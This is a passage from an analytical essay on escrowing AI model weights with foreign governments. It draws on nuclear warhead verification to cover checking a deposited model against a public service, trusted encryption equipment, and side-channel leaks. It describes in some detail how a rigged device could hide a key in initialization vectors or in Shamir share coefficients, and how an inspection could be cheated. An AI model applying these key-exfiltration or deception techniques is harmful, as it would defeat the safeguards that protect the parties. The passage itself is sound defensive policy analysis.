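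If the service doesn't reveal its probabilities, the delegates have to compare the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a statistical test for this in 2024 and applied it to 31 services that sold access to Meta's published Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't fit the published weights. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught an altered model about 77% of the time. So outsiders can detect a substitution without access to the seller's machines if they can run a trustworthy reference copy.

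Research on authenticating warheads can help in choosing how many prompts to use. In *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence*, Kütt, Philippe and colleagues (2014) consider a test that a genuine item passes 95% of the time, and repeat it until the risk of a wrong verdict is at most 0.1% for a genuine item and 1% for a fake. This takes about three tests on average if a fake passes a single test 5% of the time, and about 18 if a fake passes half the time.

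A decoy from the same family as the real model might pass 90% of the time. By the usual approximation for large samples, telling it apart from the real model with the same risks of error would take about 750 prompts. That many neutron measurements on one warhead would be infeasible, but a model can answer 750 short prompts in minutes. Kütt and colleagues say their figures cover only random errors, and the same is true of these. If some difference between the session and the service affects every prompt, using more prompts won't remove it.

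Random prompts are also unlikely to expose a model that the developer has spoiled in one narrow field, so the beneficiaries should write many of their questions about the uses they care about most. Checking the digests on the machines doesn't have this weakness, because changing even one weight changes the digest.

### Why an honest depositor's answers may not match

The same weights can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. If a chip adds 1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0 because rounding drops the 1. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ before adding the 1, it gets 1. A busy service processes many customers' requests together, and the number in the batch can change the order in which the chips add. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

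In September 2025 the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect. It gave one prompt 1,000 times to an open model with 235 billion weights, with the software set to always choose the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that the batch no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to do a job that the original software had done in 26.

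Exact comparison is therefore possible if the service and the sealing room use this kind of software on the same type of chip, but a commercial service may not want to accept the loss of speed. The delegates can instead feed the public service's answer into the deposited model one token at a time and record how probable the model finds each next token, so that one different word doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues tested a method of this type in November 2025. With 300 tokens of output, they could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version that stored each weight in four bits. Their method requires the checker to know the random numbers the service used to pick its words. Public services don't normally disclose these, so the delegates would need more text.

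Compression is a common reason for an innocent mismatch. Companies often store weights in fewer bits to serve a model more cheaply, which slightly changes its answers. At the 86.3% agreement per token that Solberg found for one whole-number model, a 20-token answer would match in full about 5% of the time if the positions were independent. The parties should agree whether the deposit contains the original weights, the compressed ones or both. Depositing both requires little more than extra disk space and lets the delegates compare the public service with the version it uses.

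A single product may also contain several models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasoned for longer. A beneficiary that received only the fast model would have genuine weights but only part of the product. The list of machines has to show which model each one runs, and the escrow agreement has to name every model in the product and the software that chooses between them. For the comparison, delegates can use the API where it lets customers request a model by name.

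The service also has safeguards around the model, such as hidden instructions and filters that block some requests and answers. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 in June 2026 and may not have changed any weights to do so. Chan and colleagues also mention the noise and watermarks that developers add to make a model harder to copy, and think it reasonable to ask the developer how it adds them. In an escrow, the developer could disclose its hidden instructions to the delegates in the room, so that the deposited model runs with the same ones. It would be unwise to let the developer switch off the safeguards for the test accounts, because the developer would then know which accounts to watch. Prompts about cooking or grammar avoid most filters, but they don't test the model's ability in the fields that the filters cover.

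Even an honest depositor will fail a strict test, but a dishonest one may pass a loose test. The parties should set the test's tolerance by rehearsing with public weights, using the same compression and a copy of the service's software. If the deposit then fails by a wide margin, the depositor has to explain why before anyone makes a key.

### Models that were never on sale

None of these comparisons works for a model that the public has never used. When Mythos 5 first came back in June 2026, only approved American organisations could use it, so a foreign beneficiary could not have opened ordinary accounts or collected months of answers. The developer may also keep its best model for its own staff, on a few machines that it could easily prepare for a visit.

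Approved customers could help if they kept their own records. A third-country testing institute that had examined the model before anyone planned the deposit could bring its transcripts to the session. An institute belonging to the depositor's government would be less reassuring. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, interviews and whistleblower programmes should also work for a wide range of claims about models. Engineers who use a model every day would probably notice if the one in the room was worse, but they work for the depositor and may be afraid to say so.

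In the Sandia panel's slides, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) ask whether inspectors could take the more drastic step of choosing a warhead at random and having the host dismantle it to confirm that its explosives would work. This would also make the remaining warheads more credible, because the host couldn't have known which one the inspectors would choose. Similarly, a developer that deposits a model every year could agree to let the beneficiaries eventually choose and open one of five obsolete models. If one of the five is a decoy, they have a 20% chance of choosing it. They could study the opened weights without restriction and compare them with everything the developer had claimed at the time. But the developer would have to give up an old model that might still be dangerous, and the beneficiaries would discover a fake only years after it was deposited.

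If the model goes on sale after the session, the beneficiaries can make the missing comparison then. They would collect fresh answers from the public service and ask the depositor for a zero-knowledge proof of how the committed weights respond to the same prompts. Until the comparison succeeds, they should record the model's identity as unverified, however well the sealing went. If the model never goes on sale, they would have only the depositor's signed manifest, the test results and whatever insiders were willing to tell them.

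## Whose equipment does the encrypting and what the witnesses learn

The beneficiaries can test the deposited model only by running it on a machine, which someone must supply. A machine from the depositor could encrypt the wrong data, answer the test prompts with a different model, or keep a copy of the key. The depositor already has the weights, so it would gain little from the copied key, but a thief could steal that copy, and the depositor might then blame the beneficiaries' custodians for the leak. A machine from a beneficiary could copy the weights, or weaken the encryption so that one government could open the file without five partners.

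### Two requirements for one instrument

Arms-control inspectors have long had the same problem, because an instrument that measures a warhead handles the owner's secrets and also produces the inspectors' evidence. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) describe what each side needs. The inspectors need authentication, which establishes that the equipment reports accurately. The host, which owns the warhead, needs certification, which establishes that the equipment reveals nothing beyond the agreed result.

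Either requirement is fairly easy to meet alone, but they conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, and whoever goes last could alter it. Los Alamos National Laboratory puts the question "Who gets it last?" at the top of a list of authentication options.

The New START treaty favoured the host. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* that inspectors who brought their own neutron counters had to send them 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle the counters during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored them between uses. The inspectors mostly checked that the counters responded to a test source. This arrangement was tolerable because the counters served mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Measuring warheads directly would need much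 stricter checks, and Vavrek and colleagues call authentication an open problem.

### Plutonium behind an information barrier

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked through the Trilateral Initiative on a way for inspectors to verify plutonium from nuclear weapons, including pieces whose shape or composition was still secret. Its solution was an information barrier, which lets an instrument measure something secret but shows the inspector only an agreed, limited result.

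The instrument recorded neutrons and gamma rays. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna disarmament research centre VCDNP, lists three properties that the instrument checked: whether plutonium was present, its mix of isotopes and its mass. Behind the barrier, electronics compared the measurements with agreed reference values, so an inspector could learn that the mass was above a threshold without learning the mass itself.

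Shea (2001) noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the countries had made no legal commitment to use any of this. Political interest in Washington and Moscow faded soon afterwards, and no commitment followed. Scientists kept working on the instrument and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. The prototype showed that the measurement was technically possible, but no inspector has relied on it to verify a state's declaration.

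MacArthur and colleagues point out that the better such a barrier protects the host's secrets, the less information inspectors have to check the host's claim. An inspector who sees only a pass can't tell whether the instrument measured the plutonium or someone rigged it to pass everything.

### What Norway and Britain built

The United Kingdom and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the British could not tell their partners anything about warhead design. Mykkeltveit (2012) describes the aim as a robust, simple and relatively inexpensive system. The two countries built a battery-powered box from standard commercial parts and connected it to a gamma-ray detector. The box checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, which indicates weapons-grade material.

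Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that in autumn 2012 the team measured plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tried it on internationally recognised standard samples. They also wrote the software in both a high-level programming language and low-level code close to the processor's own instructions, to see which version was easier to authenticate. Both governments call the box a research tool and warn that using it in a real inspection would be difficult. The project showed that two countries can design a trustworthy instrument together when both want it to work, but it is harder to keep the instrument trustworthy in the hands of a host that wants to cheat.

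An exercise in December 2010 went less well. Norwegians played inspectors from the fictional country of Luvania, and part of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment stood in for a weapons site in fictional "Torland". The hosts withheld the building plans and described the storage facility so vaguely that the inspectors misunderstood what it was for. The hosts also wouldn't discuss how the warhead containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether a seal would hold or a detector would work. Rules on explosives and fire cut short the inspectors' time inside. The inspectors left without a workable inspection strategy, partly because they couldn't rule out that the hosts would fool the detector.

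The hosts were friendly, and nobody was cheating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that a separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed participants' confidence "could be easily disrupted". Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties should settle detailed procedures for both people and equipment before anyone arrives. Delegates to a sealing session would be wise to ask for the floor plan, the wiring diagram and the fire rules months in advance.

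### A Swiss supplier with secret owners

Governments have a particular reason to distrust encryption equipment that someone else supplies. For decades, many bought it from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. The CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly ran the company together. The German broadcaster DW reports that from 1970 the two agencies rigged its machines so that they could read the messages, and that more than 120 countries bought its equipment.

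An embassy could encrypt a message with these machines and its foreign ministry could decrypt it, as customers expected. But the encrypted text only looked random, as Gizmodo explains, and the encryption was weak enough for the two agencies to break. In the 1980s these messages made up roughly 40% of the foreign government communications that American intelligence intercepted.

Swiss neutrality did not protect the company's customers. According to SecurityWeek, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, but had not told the Swiss government until late 2019. Buying from a neutral country is therefore not enough to settle whose equipment a sealing session should use.

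### How a correct ciphertext can leak its key

An encryption device at a sealing session could encrypt the right weights with the right key and still hide a copy of that key in its output. Any value the device sets itself can carry hidden information. A trial decryption would not expose the leak, just as it would not have exposed Crypto AG's machines.

For example, each piece of an AES-GCM ciphertext has an initialization vector, usually 96 bits long. If the device is supposed to pick these at random, it can instead hide the 256-bit key in three of them, encrypted so that only the device's maker can read it. The three vectors still look random to everyone else, and the file decrypts normally. The device could also encode the key in the order of the pieces, because 58 pieces can be arranged in more ways than there are 256-bit keys.

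The key shares need even more care. To divide the key $k$ among nine countries with a threshold of six, the machine chooses five random numbers $a_1, \dots, a_5$ for Shamir's curve. If its maker can predict those numbers, he needs only one card. The card gives him a point $x$ and its value $f(x)$, and he can compute

$$k = f(x) - a_1x - a_2x^2 - \dots - a_5x^5.$$

A beneficiary that supplied the machine could then open the file alone, even though the nine cards would be valid and pass every test at the session. The delegations can prevent this by supplying the five numbers themselves, the same way they jointly make the key.

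The general remedy is to fix everything the device could otherwise vary in its output. Besides the initialization vectors and labels, the script should fix the order of the files and the contents of any padding, and the delegations should supply the random values. This prevents the device from hiding the key in its output, but it could still transmit the key by radio or keep it in a hidden memory.

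### Ten devices, five taken apart

The beneficiaries can test a device before the session. Vavrek and colleagues propose recording how an instrument responds to the same long series of random settings before and after the host handles it. Their radiation detector gave slightly different readings each time, so they had to compare the results statistically. Encryption is easier to test, because the same key, file and settings must always produce exactly the same output.

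However, a rigged device may work correctly in tests and malfunction only when it is used for real. In one attack the researchers tried, malicious software duplicated 10% of the gamma-ray counts, but only during the hour of the inspection, so that a warhead missing a tenth of its fissile material would look complete. Inspectors can counter this by also testing the device with its clock set to different times. But they can't try every possible trigger, and a device rigged to malfunction only when given a file of AI weights might pass thousands of random tests.

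MacArthur and colleagues suggest random choice instead. The host examines several identical copies of the equipment in private. The inspectors then pick one for the measurement and others to take home and dismantle, and the rest stay under joint seal as spares. The host has checked every copy but can't know which one will be used. In an escrow, the depositor would be the host and could let the beneficiaries dismantle their copies freely because those copies have never held the weights.

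Suppose there are ten devices, of which the beneficiaries use one and take five apart. The depositor has altered $m$ of them. If dismantling always reveals an alteration, the cheat succeeds only when the device in use is altered and all five dismantled ones are sound:

$$P(m) = \frac{m}{10} \cdot \binom{10-m}{5} \Big/ \binom{9}{5}$$

This gives the depositor a 10% chance of cheating successfully with one altered device, 8.9% with two and 5% with three. With six or more altered, at least one must be among the five that the beneficiaries dismantle, so the cheat always fails. The depositor does best by altering one device, but the examiners would find it half the time, which should deter a government that cares about its reputation.

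These odds get much worse if the examiners are likely to miss an alteration.

| Chance that dismantling an altered device reveals it | Best number to alter | Cheat's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 3 | 15% |
| 20% | 8 | 34% |
| 10% | 10 | 59% |
| 0% | 10 | 100% |

The table also assumes that each of the five examinations is an independent chance of discovery, which is optimistic because the same engineers would probably look for the same things each time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they know about a particular trick, and that they always find it if they know about it and never find it if they don't. A depositor that altered all ten devices would then succeed 90% of the time, however many devices the engineers examined. Comparing the devices with one another wouldn't help if the weakness is in the design they share, as it may have been with Crypto AG, so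 the engineers have to compare each device with a design they have read and understood.

Random choice also requires the beneficiaries to guard the chosen device between the draw and the session. MacArthur and colleagues say that people often invoke the method but don't understand its practicalities well, and that it can become cumbersome and expensive.

### Old chips, rival machines or a shared room

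An AI server would be near the bottom of that table. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, write that nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. Stripping the chip layer by layer might reveal the design, though they doubt that this is feasible. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so inspectors who find five chips clean learn little about a sixth. Engineers can reliably image much older and simpler chips.

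The sealing procedure used one machine for everything, but the parties could run the test prompts on the AI server and do the hashing, encryption and key-splitting on a simple device. A rigged server could then still fake the model's answers, but it couldn't change the digests or the key. Building the simple device around a 1990s chip would also help, because the chip's makers could not have planned to sabotage a deposit of AI weights.

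The drawback of a simple device is that it is slow. At 10 MB a second, it would need 28 hours to encrypt a terabyte and another 28 for the trial decryption. At 1 MB a second, each pass would take eleven and a half days. The pieces are independent, so ten devices running in parallel at 10 MB a second could finish a pass in under three hours, but the parties would then have ten devices to examine.

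Another remedy is to have two machines from rival suppliers encrypt the same weights, then check that the outputs match. Harack and colleagues propose something similar for monitoring data centres, using two or more independently designed systems so that nobody has to trust any one of them. They add that a third machine, from a credible outside party, would allow further checks. In an escrow, it would also help show which of the other two was wrong if their outputs differed.

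The parties have to fix the key, the initialization vectors (also called nonces) and the file order in advance. Otherwise two uncompromised machines would produce different outputs, and a mismatch would not show that either had been compromised. Fixing these inputs also prevents either machine from hiding a key in its output without causing a mismatch. The parties have to fix the key shares in advance for the same reasons, and the delegates can compare them by having both machines display a digest of each share.

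Requiring the two machines' outputs to match therefore protects both sides. It also largely settles the question of who examines the equipment last, because the depositor and the beneficiaries can each be the last to examine their own machine. The programs must also be independent, since a shared software library could make both machines produce the same wrong result.

Comparing the two machines' outputs can't detect a machine that gives the right output and secretly keeps the weights. The delegates can notice a false ciphertext as long as one machine is uncompromised, but keeping the weights secret requires each machine to be either uncompromised or unable to communicate. If each has a 10% chance of containing a hidden transmitter, using two raises the chance that at least one does from 10% to 19%. The depositor should therefore insist on a shielded room and on destroying the storage in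 both machines before either leaves.

The parties could therefore build the room together. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre in neutral territory whose hardware both sides inspect as it goes in and then monitor continuously. Delegates at a 2011 workshop held by Norway and the United Kingdom thought that a dedicated facility could make warhead inspections easier, but that many technical problems would remain and the cost might be prohibitive. An escrow would need one shielded room instead of a plant for dismantling warheads, and the parties could reuse it for every new model. However, building the room together would not show them what is inside a modern chip.

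The best arrangement probably combines two simple encryption devices, one from each side, whose outputs must match, with a room that both sides have built or at least searched. Choosing those devices at random would also help, since engineers could understand what they found inside. The AI server would remain the weak point, and the beneficiaries should give less weight to its answers than to the digests.

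### What the witnesses may carry

The depositor also has to consider that a witness might copy the weights. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Copying that much data at 100 MB a second would take almost three hours, so a witness couldn't do it unnoticed in a brief moment at the machine, but a card hidden in an unsealed port could finish in a morning. Witnesses should leave phones, watches and all other electronics outside, and the parties need to agree in advance on how to handle hearing aids and other medical devices.

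Witnesses need to take their evidence home. A SHA-256 digest is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so each delegate can copy the digests of the weights and the ciphertext, the key commitment and the seal numbers onto one sheet of paper. The depositor's security officers may read these notes before the delegates leave the building but must not alter or keep them. The parties can take photographs with one jointly owned camera and review them together before each side gets a copy.

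The witnesses should not see the model's configuration files, the software that serves it or the operator's full screen. The beneficiaries do, however, have to read the source code of the program that seals the file, which needn't contain any of the developer's secrets.

### What sizes, timings and answers disclose

A witness who can only take notes still learns about the model from the size of the ciphertext. At one byte per weight, a terabyte of ciphertext means a trillion weights. If the files are separate, their number and sizes may also suggest how many layers the model has. A witness who can time the model's output may also be able to work out an upper limit on how many weights it uses for each token, which a competitor would like to know. Suppose the server's memory delivers 20 terabytes a second and the model produces 200 tokens a second for a single user. The server can read at most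 100 GB of weights for each token, so the model uses at most 100 billion of its trillion weights per token. This assumes that the software doesn't produce several tokens in one pass, as some does.

The depositor can hide most of this at little cost.

| What a witness can observe | What it may disclose | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the ciphertext | Number of weights | Pad the file with zeros to an agreed size |
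| Number and sizes of files | Number and type of layers | Pack everything into one file |
| Length of each pass | Size of the file | Process the padding too |
| Speed of the answers | How many weights each token uses | Hold the answers and show them at a fixed time |
| Probabilities of each token | Material for imitating the model | Compare them inside the machine and show only the result |
| Power use and noise | Possibly some of the data | Run on batteries and ban measuring instruments |

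The power supply is a serious risk. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it, even when confidential computing protects the chip. An AI server that draws 10 kW could run the test prompts for several hours on a battery the size of an electric car's instead of outside power.

The answers are harder to limit, because the beneficiaries came to see them. But the text and probabilities for 750 prompts are only a small sample of the model's behaviour and would help a rival very little if the model is already on sale. For a secret model, the parties could use an information barrier. The delegates would enter their prompts and the expected answers, and the machine would display only a pass or a fail for each. A thousand results contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, so they can't reveal much about the weights.

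But the beneficiaries would then have to rely on the AI server to report every result correctly, and it is the machine they are least able to examine. If the model is already public, I would drop the barrier and let the delegates read the answers. Otherwise, the depositor will probably insist on the barrier, and the beneficiaries will have to accept weaker evidence.

### How much the session adds to the risk of theft

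Current guidance on protecting weights gives the depositor reason to be cautious. Harack and colleagues, summarising a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, report that few if any institutions could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. They add that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be secure against such an attack, and that making one secure would take years of intense work. A room that nine countries have helped to prepare would also be vulnerable.

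The session can still follow much of the guidance. The depositor can encrypt the drive under a temporary key and send that key separately, in line with the SL5 Standard's rule on encrypted media. The weights would then be readable for only a day or two, and only inside the machines in the room, which have no network connection.

For a model on public sale, the session adds modestly to the existing risk of theft. The same weights are in the memory of many machines that serve customers online at all hours, and a foreign intelligence service may find those easier to attack than a shielded room full of suspicious witnesses. But the session does give foreign officials an unusual chance to get near the weights, and a theft could not be undone.

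The balance is different for a model that the developer keeps on a few well-guarded machines for its own staff. Taking it into a shared room could be the greatest security risk it ever faces. The depositor would have good reason to wait until the model is on general sale, when the beneficiaries can also compare the deposited copy with the public service. Until then, the beneficiaries would have to rely on the previous deposit.
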